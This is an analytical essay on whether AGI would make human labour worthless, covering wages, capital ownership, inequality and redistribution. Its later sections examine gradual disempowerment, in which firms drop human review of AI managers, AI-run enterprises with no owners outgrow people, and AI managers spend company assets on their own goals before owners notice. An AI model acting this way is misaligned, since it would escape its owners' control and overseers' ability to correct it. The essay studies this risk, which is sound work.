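Tabarrok's *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025) adds that automation creates demand for labour elsewhere. When machines make something cheaper, people can spend more on other things, some of which take a lot of human work. The printing press automated the most laborious part of an author's work, and demand for books grew so much that more people became authors. Automation also leaves some labour underused, which gives inventors a reason to find new tasks for it.

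Tabarrok responds to the objection that AGI is different by arguing that ordinary workers have already faced competition from large numbers of more capable people. Over three centuries, population growth, cities and better transport brought tens or hundreds of millions more people into the average person's labour market. Many of them were better at every task than the least skilled workers, whose incomes rose anyway. But a company can copy an AI system, and nobody could copy those workers. This would be the main difference between AGI and earlier competitors, and it is where the precedent is weakest.

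### A machine that is better at both tasks

Suppose a company owns a machine that can design circuit boards or do medical check-ups, and the company can also hire a person for either job.

| | Designs per hour | Check-ups per hour | Designs given up for each check-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The machine is faster at both tasks, but the person gives up less of the other task to do each check-up and so has the comparative advantage in check-ups.

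If the company needs two check-ups and the machine does them, they take 24 minutes, and the machine can make six designs in the rest of the hour. If a person does the check-ups, the machine can make ten designs, so hiring the person adds four. At $10 a design, the person's hour is worth $40, and competing employers will bid the wage up to about that much. An eight-hour day pays $320, four times the $80 that the packer in the first section needed to live on.

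Now suppose the price of a design falls to $2 and nothing else changes. The person still has the comparative advantage in check-ups, and hiring them still adds four designs an hour. But four designs are now worth $8, so a day's work pays at most $64, which is too little to live on.

Comparative advantage means that both sides gain from trade, but a person's gain can be too small to buy food. Matthew Barnett made this objection in January 2025 in an essay for the research group Epoch AI.

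Comparative advantage may not even guarantee that people and machines trade. On his podcast in June 2026, Patel suggested to the economists Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, and Philip Trammell, of Epoch and Stanford, that people would be hard to fit into production built around machines that think thousands of times faster. Trammell agreed that a person could reduce the speed or quality of the whole product. Suppose a person saves a machine 24 minutes an hour. If the machine has to spend those 24 minutes explaining and checking the work, the company has no reason to hire the person at any wage.

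### If machines are cheap to copy

The wage in the example depends on the value of an hour of machine time, which is $100 when designs sell for $10 and $20 when they sell for $2. The person saves 0.4 hours of machine time and so earns at most 40% of that value, much as workers in Restrepo's model earn the value of the compute they save. Smith and Barnett disagree mainly about whether machine time will stay valuable.

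Barnett expects companies to add AI workers about as fast as they can make the hardware. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge project. If copying AI workers is cheap, companies will keep adding them until an hour of AI work earns only what it costs to provide.

Smith replies that abundant AI makes society richer, and a richer society finds more uses for AI, so the value of AI's best use keeps rising however much compute there is. Recent prices partly support this. According to Patel, the H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although newer chips are better and the world has far more compute.

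The longer history of computing is less encouraging, because computing's share of the economy has fallen even as the number of transistors has soared. Trammell jokes that Moore's law, the rule that computing power per dollar doubles every year or two, means that the value of computation halves every 18 months. Smith also points out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, but each new factory has produced far more computing power than the one before, so compute has still become cheaper.

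### If land and energy are scarce

Cheap machines would make many goods cheaper, so a lower wage might still buy enough to live on. Food and housing may not get cheaper in the same way, because they need land and energy, which machines also use.

Suppose land is the only scarce resource, and the land that feeds and houses a person for a day could instead power a machine for ten hours. A day of the person's work saves only 3.2 hours of machine time. To the machine's owner, the land is worth about three times what the person can earn, whatever its price per acre, so the person can't afford to live on it.

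If computer chips are scarce instead, people do much better. A chip shortage makes machine time more valuable, so employers are willing to pay people more. It doesn't make food more expensive, because people don't need chips to live. Smith's argument depends on a limit of this kind. In his 2026 introduction, he says the economic danger is that AI will take too much land and energy, and he supports legal limits on data centres.

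Barnett adds land to the kind of formula that Korinek uses:

output = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

A is the level of technology, L counts human and machine workers together, K is other capital and W is land. The exponents add up to 1, and c is the exponent on land. If L and K both grow by some factor while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by that factor raised to the power −c. With c at 0.1, a thousandfold increase in workers and capital halves the wage unless A doubles.

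Better technology could easily outweigh that for a while, and Barnett thinks wages may well hold up for many years after AGI. But he argues that technology can't improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Such a limit makes it plausible that wages will eventually fall, but it gives little indication of when, because a century of 1% growth multiplies productivity by only 2.7, which is nowhere near a physical limit.

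Machines also remove the subsistence floor under wages. They would keep working even if wages were too low for people to live on, so wages could fall to the cost of running a machine, which may be below that floor.

### Barnett's odds and what economists expect

Barnett guessed that wages had about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He did not calculate these odds from his model. He also did not predict mass starvation, since people might live on dividends, state benefits or charity.

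Economists in more recent surveys expect milder effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public about three scenarios. In the "rapid" one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave it a 14% chance on average. If it happened, they expected labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed roughly half of that fall, about 10 million lost jobs, to AI.

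The economists were very unsure about that figure. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, gives a range of 45.5% to 61%, which the economists thought had an 80% chance of containing the true number. Even at the bottom of that range, nearly half of adults would be working or looking for work, which is hard to imagine if few jobs paid enough to live on. But participation is only an indirect guide to wages, and the range leaves out the most extreme outcomes.

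Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Smith and Barnett, for example, both assume machines that can do everything but disagree about the economic effects.

Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports on a May 2026 poll of American economists. More than half agreed that AI would hurt the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers in advanced countries within ten years, and 13% disagreed. Most were uncertain whether AI would substantially raise unemployment. One respondent, Erik Hurst, told the Clark Center, which ran the poll, that technologies that displace labour have historically reduced labour force participation instead of raising unemployment. Lower earnings for many lawyers or programmers would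 be painful, but much milder than the outcome Barnett describes.

### How people differ from horses

The world has about 40% fewer horses than in 1890, and Europe about 90% fewer. Comparative advantage did not prevent this decline. Smith explains that feed became cheaper, but stables took up valuable city land, and looking after horses took people's time. Once motor vehicles arrived, that land and time were worth more in other uses. A horse's work no longer covered the cost of keeping it, so owners stopped keeping horses.

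Tabarrok's follow-up, *What About the Horses?*, argues that people will fare better than horses did. Engines were perfect substitutes for horses, but he thinks AI won't be a perfect substitute for people. He adds that people can use new tools to become more productive. The first point fits today's machines, but it assumes that the kind of AGI Barnett worries about won't exist. The second is weaker than it looks, because machines can use the new tools too, and because Leontief's horses also became more productive by the usual measure while tractors were replacing them.

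Other differences matter more. People can own property, so a person whose work is worth nothing might live on the income from a machine. People can also vote, and Smith expects most governments to restrict AI's use of energy, or tax its owners, before they let citizens go hungry. He mentions that growing cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century. The famine shows that a market alone may not protect people. It also supports the idea that votes do, since Indians couldn't vote out their colonial rulers.

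Finally, people are customers, and they may care who does the work. Imas points out that a horse was only a means to an end, so nobody minded if a lorry delivered the coal instead. Horses still work in racing and riding, where customers pay for the horse itself.

### Work that customers want a person to do

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that customers value more because a person is involved. He includes care, teaching, therapy, hospitality, art and performance. He gives the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its work and ran its shops with fewer staff, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop.

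He expects AI to move workers into this sector much as machinery moved them off farms. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do today. Food became cheap, and because people could eat only so much, they spent the rest of their money on other things. If AI makes most goods cheap, people may spend more on human company and attention, as richer households already do.

Imas also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Making a print exclusive raised its value by 44% if a person had made it, but by only 21% if AI had. This suggests that human work can keep some scarcity value that machine work lacks, at least in art. The result may not carry over to care, because patients who want a human nurse don't usually want one for exclusivity. Conlon and Schwardmann's game buyers also didn't clearly prefer human designs when they knew who had made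 them.

Trammell shows in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) how even a mild taste for human work could keep the labour share high. His example measures a consumer's satisfaction as:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person, and L is the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one. But each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the one before, and consumers pay for an extra unit in proportion to what it adds. If L stays at 1, the shares of spending are as follows.

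| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Share of spending that goes to human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Trammell doesn't expect this, because it depends on machines continuing to make more of the same goods. An economist in Mongolia a thousand years ago might have predicted that people would get tired of extra horses, cheese and yurts and eventually spend all their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. Advanced AI could invent new products much faster.

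He also thinks other scarce things, such as natural beaches and patented products, will compete with human work for people's money. Time is scarce too, so if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people may not want to spend an evening at a mediocre concert even when the ticket is free. Many people already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver.

Imas replied on the podcast that performers are the wrong comparison. A doctor fills in insurance forms, phones drug companies and talks to patients. If machines did everything except deliver the diagnosis and offer support, and patients paid more to have a person do those two things, the job would belong to the relational sector. But nobody has measured how much more customers would pay for a person in most jobs, and Imas says his account fails if that premium is too small or applies to too few jobs.

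### Whether such work could employ most people

Imas says the sectors he has in mind employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. One percentage point of labour force participation is about 2.76 million people, which puts the labour force at about 173 million, so these sectors employ just under 30% of it. They would have to grow by about three quarters to employ half. The decline of farming was a larger change, but it took a century.

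The 50 million jobs also include a lot of work that customers don't particularly want a person to do, such as planning a school's timetables and cleaning its floors. If machines took over these tasks, each school or hospital might need fewer people, even if parents and patients insisted on a human teacher or nurse.

Customers' time also limits the demand for human services. Half the American workforce is roughly a quarter of the population. If they all spent 40 hours a week giving individual attention, the average person would have to receive ten hours of it a week. This is possible, since small children and frail people need far more than that, but everyone else would have to choose it over whatever machines offered for the same ten hours. Concerts and classes don't help, because an hour of the performer's or teacher's work takes up an hour of every attendee's time. Making furniture by hand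 takes up none of the customer's time, but people would have to value a handmade chair enough to choose it over a better machine-made one.

Even if customers want human work, the pay may be very unequal. Trammell notes that a few star entertainers could keep the labour share high while typical workers earn an ever smaller part of national income. But average pay could rise despite a smaller labour share if output grew fast enough. Imas thinks the labour share may fall and that his account works best for rich countries. Poorer countries that depend on making goods for rich ones could lose that work without gaining many customers who can pay for human attention.

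Demand for human work also depends on customers having an income. Patel points out that carers, teachers and musicians would spend part of their wages on machine-made goods, but machines wouldn't spend anything on their services. That money returns to workers only if the machines' owners spend it on human work or the state redistributes it. If ownership is widespread, millions of people can pay for lessons and care, but if a few people own nearly everything, most workers depend on what those few choose to buy. Trammell expects wealth to concentrate among people who would rather keep investing it than spend it.

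## Whether owning capital would secure people's income

People who can't live on wages could live on the income from machines they own, if courts keep enforcing property rights so that owners always receive that income. But they would need to own enough capital, and most people own very little.

### Why income from machines can outgrow wages

A haulier can keep buying lorries, but a driver can sell only the hours in one working life. Training can make those hours more valuable, but it can't add to them. *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor* (Ray and Mookherjee, 2021) shows that this difference can drive labour's share of income to zero even if technology never improves.

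In one model, people save part of their income, and firms use the savings to build machines. As machines become plentiful, their work gets cheaper compared with human work, so firms automate more tasks. Workers move into tasks that people still do more cheaply, until machines become cheap enough to take those over too. For this to continue, machines must also be able to build other machines. Otherwise, rising wages in the factories that make them would push up their price.

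The result also assumes that automation is technically possible in every industry, that some households are patient enough to keep saving, and that people don't spend a growing part of their income on human work. Imas expects that part to grow, and if he is right, labour may keep a positive share of income.

Wages can still rise without limit in this model, as long as people remain productive enough in some essential jobs and others can afford to retrain for them. Suppose a family earns $50,000 a year from wages, which grow by 1% a year, and $10,000 from investments, which grows by 4%. After a century, it earns about $135,000 a year from wages and $505,000 from investments. Its wages have nearly tripled, but their share of its income has fallen from 83% to 21%. A family with the same wages that never had any investments would earn only the $135,000.

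### Owning the machine that replaces you

In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, the economist Richard Freeman imagines a robot that can do your job and bring in the same income. If you own the robot, you keep your income and gain free time, but if somebody else owns it, you have to look for new work at lower pay. Freeman concludes that workers need to own part of the capital that replaces them.

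He particularly favours employee ownership, such as shares held in trust for the staff, stock options or a share of the profits. Firms that offer these perform better on average, which he attributes to people working harder and smarter. He has less faith in trade unions, which have weakened, or in welfare spending, which must compete for money with the costs of an ageing population.

Employee ownership gives people shares through their jobs, so it does nothing for a graduate whom nobody hires. Once machines do the work, the firm also no longer gains from motivating its staff with shares. Workers who put their savings into their employer's shares can lose their job and their savings if a rival automates first. Pension funds and mutual funds, which Freeman also recommends, spread that risk over many companies. But most people would still have to buy their stake while they earned wages, and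 replacing a $50,000 salary takes $1 million at a 5% return.

### Who owns capital now

Few American households have $1 million. Even in the richest age group, households headed by someone aged 75 or over, the median net worth was $504,000 in 2025, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*.

The richest 1% of US households own 32.5% of household wealth, the highest share since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989, and the poorer half own 2.3% (Beren, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, 2026). The top group's wealth is about $55 trillion (Federal Reserve, *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*, 2026), so the poorer half have a little under $4 trillion, or less than $60,000 for each of their roughly 67 million households. At a 5% return, $60,000 pays $3,000 a year, or about $8 a day, compared with the $80 a day that the packer in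 the first section needed.

Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent rise in wealth inequality mainly to three years of stock market gains, so machines are not necessarily the reason for the record. A crash could reverse some of the rise. Income inequality fell slightly between 2022 and 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026).

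Shares are probably the easiest way for ordinary people to own part of the companies that use machines. The poorer half of households held only 1.1% of shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). In *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, Beren (2026) writes that about 56% of families own some shares, mostly through funds and retirement accounts, and 19% own shares directly. The median direct holding is worth $30,000, which would pay $1,500 a year at a 5% return. The average is $524,300 because a few families own far more.

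Pensions are more widely spread. The richest 0.1% have 1.2% of the money in defined contribution pensions, whose value depends on investments, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026). The next 0.9% have 10.6%, according to its *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* (2026). The top 1% therefore have about 12% of these pensions, compared with almost a third of all wealth. But pensions are meant for old age, so they would be little help to a 30-year-old without work.

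According to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate. A home saves its owner rent but doesn't provide income to buy food.

Without wages, most American households would depend on the state, their relatives or selling what they own. Many would run short of money almost at once. Only 63% of adults could pay an unexpected $400 bill with cash or its equivalent, according to Native Finance's *Fed Survey Finds Americans Still Feel Financially Stable Despite Inflation Pressures* (2026). State pensions also depend on wages, because American workers and employers fund them mainly through taxes on pay.

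### Inequality after full automation

Trammell and Patel published their essay in December 2025 in response to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when extra equipment was of little use without workers to operate it. As the rich built more factories, they needed more workers, so wages rose and the return on capital fell.

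Full automation would end this correction, because robots could use the extra hammers. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest when full automation arrived, or their heirs, especially those who saved the most.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and all capital earned the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth, with a coefficient of about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

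They expect an even higher figure, because rich and poor own different kinds of capital. The Gini coefficient for shares in listed companies is over 0.9. An ordinary house doesn't help make robots or computer chips, and it isn't a luxury that the very rich would compete to buy. Small investors also find it hard to buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. But the other 81% is in listed companies, so anyone with savings can buy a stake in most American corporate capital.

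High returns could turn small savings into a substantial income, though they would not help families with nothing to invest. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates after full automation to be many times higher than 5%. At 50%, the $60,000 that the average household in the poorer half owns would earn $30,000 a year, but only if it were invested in machines rather than a home.

Financial mistakes would also become permanent. Someone who wastes an inheritance today can get a job and start saving again. Without wages, a family that spent its capital could never earn it back, and neither could its descendants.

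### Replies to Trammell and Patel

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) agrees that AI could raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70% or 80%, but doubts that it would reach 100%. For that to happen, either machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people, or investing in more of them would have to stay profitable forever. If savers want a return of 3% a year for waiting to spend their money, and newer models make equipment lose 30% of its value each year, an extra machine has to earn about 33% a year to be worth buying, however many machines already exist.

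Obsolescence may limit the growth of machine work less than Albrecht suggests. The progress that makes last year's machines less valuable also lets investors buy more machine work for the same money, so the amount can keep growing. Scarce land or energy could limit that growth more.

Albrecht also argues that the main remedy Trammell and Patel propose, a progressive tax on capital, would hurt workers. If a tax cuts savers' returns below what they require, they spend their money instead of investing it, so firms have fewer machines for people to work with and wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop investors from moving their money abroad but not from spending it.

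This objection is strongest while most people still earn wages. Once their work is worth almost nothing, a tax can't reduce their pay much, and they gain whatever the government gives them. The tax could still slow growth, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge. In a later addition to the essay, they note that a flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds shared equally, wouldn't discourage saving. But it would let ownership become ever more concentrated, and they want ownership spread widely because they think it brings power.

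In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi is less worried about inequality, because after full automation a very small tax could make everyone rich by today's standards. American output is about $90,000 per person, so giving everyone $27,000 a year would take 30% of output today, but only 3% if output grew tenfold. The payments would be hardest to fund before the boom, when machines may have replaced many workers but output has not yet grown much. Zvi also points out that the essay he is discussing assumes people will go on owning the capital, rather than AI systems owning it.

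### If some enterprises have no owners

In this hypothetical example, people start with 99% of all wealth and reinvest enough of their income for their wealth to grow by 3% a year. Machine-run enterprises start with the other 1%, pay nothing out and grow by 10% a year.

| Years from the start | People's wealth | Enterprises' wealth | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 50 | 434 | 117 | 79% |
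| 75 | 909 | 1,272 | 42% |
| 100 | 1,903 | 13,781 | 12% |

After 100 years, people are 19 times richer but hold only about 12% of total wealth. They lose economic power relative to the enterprises, but not in absolute terms unless the enterprises bid up the price of land and food faster than people's wealth grows.

The result depends mainly on whether anyone owns the enterprises. A company that pays no dividends still belongs to its shareholders, who can sell some shares when they need money. If people own all the shares, they own all the wealth throughout, and it grows 157-fold in a century. That wealth may still be divided very unequally, but people as a group have lost nothing to machines.

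People's share can fall to 12% only if the enterprises belong to no one, or to AI systems that can legally own property. Charitable foundations already hold wealth that no one owns. American law requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but Trammell and Patel say they can largely avoid this requirement.

The gap in growth rates matters almost as much. If people saved more and their wealth grew by 6% a year, they would still hold 71% after a century. Alternatively, a yearly tax of 6.4% on the enterprises' wealth would cut its growth to 3% and keep the enterprises' share at 1%. The example assumes 10% growth for 100 years, which no economy has ever achieved. Such growth is plausible only if machines can build more machines with very little human help.

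### What each remedy needs

Some remedies give people capital, while others tax the owners of capital and pay people an income.

| Remedy | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|
| Capital grants | An early start, good investments, and recipients who don't spend the capital |
| Public wealth fund | An enormous amount of money, and governments that don't raid it |
| Tax on capital | A way to value private companies, and cooperation between countries |
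| Tax on compute | A way to measure its use, and cooperation between countries |
| Basic income | A reliable source of money, and lasting political support |

Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, perhaps with a "baby bonus" for every child. If the government invested $10,000 for each newborn at a 5% return, the grant would grow to about $24,000 by age 18 and then pay $1,200 a year. At 20%, it would grow to $266,000 and pay $53,000 a year. A modest grant could therefore replace a wage only if returns rose a great deal. Trammell and Patel also think the state may have to limit how fast people can spend their capital, so that nobody ends up with nothing.

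A public wealth fund avoids that problem, because people get the income but can't sell the assets. It could also buy into private companies that are closed to small savers. But paying each of 340 million Americans $12,000 a year would take a fund of about $82 trillion at a 5% return, nearly half of all American household wealth, or about $20 trillion at a 20% return. Governments could start with a smaller fund and reinvest its profits, but people who lost their jobs in the meantime would need other help.

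Taxes can raise money at once, but capital can move. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, the investor can put all new investment into the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that at a 5% return, it takes around a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one. At a 100% return, it takes a year. Land can't move to another country, but land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so a tax on them couldn't raise more than that.

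A tax on compute would also affect wages directly by raising the price of machine work. If the packer needs $80 a day and the machine costs $70, a tax of $20 a day would make the packer competitive again. But if the machine's cost falls to $10, the tax would have to be more than $70, and customers would pay for a person to do work that a machine could do for an eighth of the price. The tax would also give companies a strong reason to move their data centres abroad.

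A basic income needs a tax or a public fund to pay for it, so it complements those remedies. In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, Bond and Kremens (2023) favour a tax-funded basic income for an economy in which all income goes to the owners of capital. It can start without years of investment, and recipients don't have to choose shares or resist selling them. But a government can cut it as quickly as it introduced it, and people without wages or capital would then have no other income.

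National schemes would also leave out most people in poor countries, which have little capital to tax. Those countries have been catching up partly by combining imported equipment with plentiful labour, and Trammell and Patel expect this to slow or stop once machines can do the work. Richer countries would then have to share some of their income with people who can't vote in their elections.

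## Whether people would keep control of the organisations they own

People who own machines could still lose control of them. Control means being able to decide what an organisation does, and to stop it. A shareholder who cannot understand or change their company's decisions may have an income but no control. That income depends on the people or machines that run the company, and on a state that protects shareholders.

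### Why firms would hand decisions to machines

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures on firms to let machines make decisions.

Competition is one reason owners might hand decisions to AI. Suppose two wholesalers use the same AI to set prices, and it proposes 500 changes a day. One wholesaler lets the AI make the changes itself. The other has a manager check each change, which takes five minutes, so the manager can check only 96 in an eight-hour day. The second firm has to hire five more managers or leave about four fifths of the changes waiting. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investment and supplies too, so that firms with strict human oversight fall behind.

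This assumes that the unchecked decisions are good. If the AI makes mistakes as costly as those of the AI shop managers, checking pays for itself, and a manager can save time by checking only the largest changes. A law could also require every wholesaler to check, so that none would be at a disadvantage to a domestic rival that didn't. But the law might not cover foreign rivals, and approval can become a formality, as it nearly did for the recruiters at micro1 who seldom opened the interview recordings.

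Machines are also easy to copy. A firm can put copies of one AI manager in charge of a hundred branches at once, which it can't do with an outstanding human manager. Investors may therefore prefer firms that expand this way. But copies share their faults. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, who warns that one defect in a model can cause harm at every business that uses it. Insurers and lenders therefore have a reason to want firms to use a variety of managers, perhaps including some humans.

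Lighter rules give machines another advantage. Employers have to pay workers a minimum wage, meet safety standards and contribute to social security. If the packer's $90 wage costs the depot another $10 in contributions, a $95 machine is cheaper. The European Union and some American states now regulate AI in hiring, so it is too strong to say, as Kulveit and colleagues did in January 2025, that AI works in a "regulatory vacuum". But those rules mostly concern how machines treat people and do not change the difference in payroll costs. Governments could reduce that difference by taxing pay less and machines more.

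Finally, people may stop acquiring skills before machines can do the work. A student has little reason to train for ten years if a machine may be able to do the job eight years from now, and an employer has little reason to pay for the training. Firms then have fewer skilled people, so they depend more on machines and are less able to tell whether the machines are doing the work well. The shortage should raise skilled workers' pay, but this will attract newcomers only if they expect the high pay to outlast their training. The recent fall in junior hiring in occupations exposed to automation would fit this pattern, though employers may have cut back for other reasons.

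### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People sometimes steer the economy on purpose, by striking or by boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people's unplanned influence as consumers and workers matters more. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, so most firms have to make things that people want, and they need workers who are willing to make them. If machines do the work, a harmful business can easily get the labour it needs, and strikes become less effective.

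In relative disempowerment, people stay well off while their influence over what the economy produces shrinks. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and consumers buy 70 of them. If output grows to 2,000 and consumers buy 100, they are 43% better off but direct only 5% of what the economy makes, down from 70%. The rest might go into data centres and machines that build more machines, which would still count as economic growth.

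Absolute disempowerment means that people can't meet their basic needs, and Kulveit and colleagues describe several ways it could happen. Machine-run businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppliers could stop maintaining things that only people need, such as food distribution, because serving machines pays better. Markets could also become too fast and complicated for people to take part in, so people couldn't correct either problem. Some goods might still be abundant, so a person could have unlimited entertainment in virtual worlds but be unable to afford a home.

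Firms could keep trading with each other even if most people had no money to spend. A chip maker can sell to a data centre, which sells compute to a robot maker, which sells robots to the chip maker. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect that much of the economy could run in such loops, and that a few rich owners or governments could direct the rest towards projects of their own, such as settling Mars. An obvious objection is that firms need people to buy what they make. Javier Milei, Argentina's president, makes a version of it in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Office of the President, 2026), arguing that a divided world in which demand can't keep up with supply "will simply grind to a halt". This is a good argument against a future in which factories fill warehouses with shoes that nobody can buy, but it is weaker against an economy that stops making shoes and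 produces goods for other firms instead.

But owners normally expand a business because they hope to benefit from it. As long as people own and can direct the firms, some of the output should reach people, even if only a few. A loop that never pays anyone can continue only if the managers ignore the owners or the firms have no owners. Milei's reply therefore works best if AI managers do what the owners want, and even then it applies only to people who own something or whom the owners choose to support.

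### Owners in name only

Shareholders had trouble controlling managers long before AI. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described the problem in 1932 in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. When thousands of people each own a tiny part of a company, the managers effectively run it. Suppose someone owns $10,000 of shares in a $1 billion company. If they spend a week studying the accounts and stop the managers from wasting $1 million, their share of the saving is $10.

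Shareholders still have some power. They can elect directors, request information and raise concerns with managers (Behar, 2026, *Trump is driving capital out of capitalism*). Behar, who runs the shareholder advocacy group As You Sow, argues that American policy is weakening these rights. Shareholders can also sell their shares, and if enough of them do, the falling price may attract a buyer who replaces the managers.

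The essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that owners would find AI managers much harder to control than human ones. AI managers would know more than the owners, work faster and coordinate more easily with other AI systems, often in new industries that investors barely understood. The essay also argues that even today, ownership mostly protects investors from the worst abuses and gives them little say in how a company is run. People could therefore lose control to machines long before they lost any wealth, while still holding their shares and their seats on oversight boards.

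Shareholders in large companies have grown much richer since 1932 despite their weak control, which is reassuring. One reason is that managers often own shares themselves, care about their reputations and can go to prison for fraud. These incentives may not work on an AI manager. Owners could switch it off or replace it, but they would have to notice the problem first, and the business would have to survive the change.

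AI could also help owners supervise their companies. A small investor can't pay an accountant to read every contract a company signs, but an AI might do it for a few dollars. One commenter on the essay argues that if AI reliably did what its owners wanted, the conflict between owners and managers would disappear. People who held most of the capital would then also have most of the managers and workers on their side.

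This reply depends more than any other on AI doing what its owners want, and on owners being able to tell whether it does. An AI auditor may share the blind spots of an AI manager built on the same model, so owners would be wise to use models from different developers. Owners may also disagree with each other. If a company's founder holds most of the votes, an AI that obeys the founder perfectly may leave small shareholders with less power than they have now.

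Kulveit and colleagues argue that even perfectly obedient AI would not guarantee that people keep control. Competition between owners could still drive up the price of land or force all of them to drop a safeguard they would have liked to keep. They suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. These figures could reveal a loss of control that wealth statistics would miss.

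### What happened to the aristocracy

*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* also compares human owners with Europe's landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics, so they should have been ideally placed to own the new factories and railways. But within 100 to 200 years they had lost their dominance, in many countries without violence.

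The essay attributes this to a change in the form of capital. Aristocrats owned land and understood farming, but the growth was in industries they found hard to judge. Industrialists often began with a small loan and one factory, then reinvested the profits, so they didn't have to give investors much of the business. Spreading money across the whole economy would have helped the aristocrats, but that is difficult even now. Index funds mostly hold large, established companies, and ordinary savers can't buy a piece of every start-up. Whatever growth the existing owners miss goes to newcomers, who reinvest it. If people lost 1% of their share in each round of investment, they would have about half of it left after 69 rounds.

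Commenters on the essay disagreed about how the nobility's descendants have fared. One pointed out that they are still very rich on average. Another replied that today's British peers are a tiny remnant, since nobles made up several per cent of the population in some eighteenth-century countries and few of their descendants can live on rents from land. The essay accepts that many descendants of aristocrats probably live better than they would have without industry, so the comparison supports relative disempowerment far more than absolute disempowerment. Another commenter doubted that disempowerment would be bad if AI systems deserved moral concern, but that is a separate question from whether it would happen.

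The comparison also has a large gap, because the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were people, and the law let them own what they built. Machines could overtake human owners in the same way only if the machines themselves, or enterprises that nobody owned, could hold assets.

### Whether machines could hold assets under company law

A company can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. A machine has no such legal standing, so its best way to hold assets is to run a company.

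Delaware, where more than two thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be human (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Count AIs*). The rules for limited liability companies (LLCs) are more flexible. John Nay, who runs the compliance software company Norm Ai, argued in 2023 that nothing in several states' law clearly stops an AI from operating a company with no human in charge. He recalls that argument in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), written with Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez. She has said that AI probably couldn't start an LLC in Delaware because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, according to Government Technology. Both statements can be true, since a person could set up a company and then let an AI run it. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise some organisations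 that use software rules in place of human managers.

Arbel and colleagues propose a kind of company called an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, run by AI and owned by identifiable people. They want to solve a liability problem. If forty copies of three models cause an accident together, a court may be unable to work out which of them were responsible. Every A-corp would have a secure digital key. An AI manager with full access could spend the company's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits. It could also issue limited keys to other AI systems, such as one that allowed purchases of up to $100. Each action would leave a record that led back to the A-corp and its owners.

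Humans would clearly own an A-corp but might not clearly control it. The owners could take out all the money as dividends and close the company. Arbel and colleagues expect that owners of a successful A-corp might instead let its AI managers spend some of the assets on the AI's own goals, as a kind of salary. An AI with full access could also spend the money before the owners knew. To prevent this, the owners would have to limit what the AI could do with its key, which would sacrifice some of the speed they hired it for.

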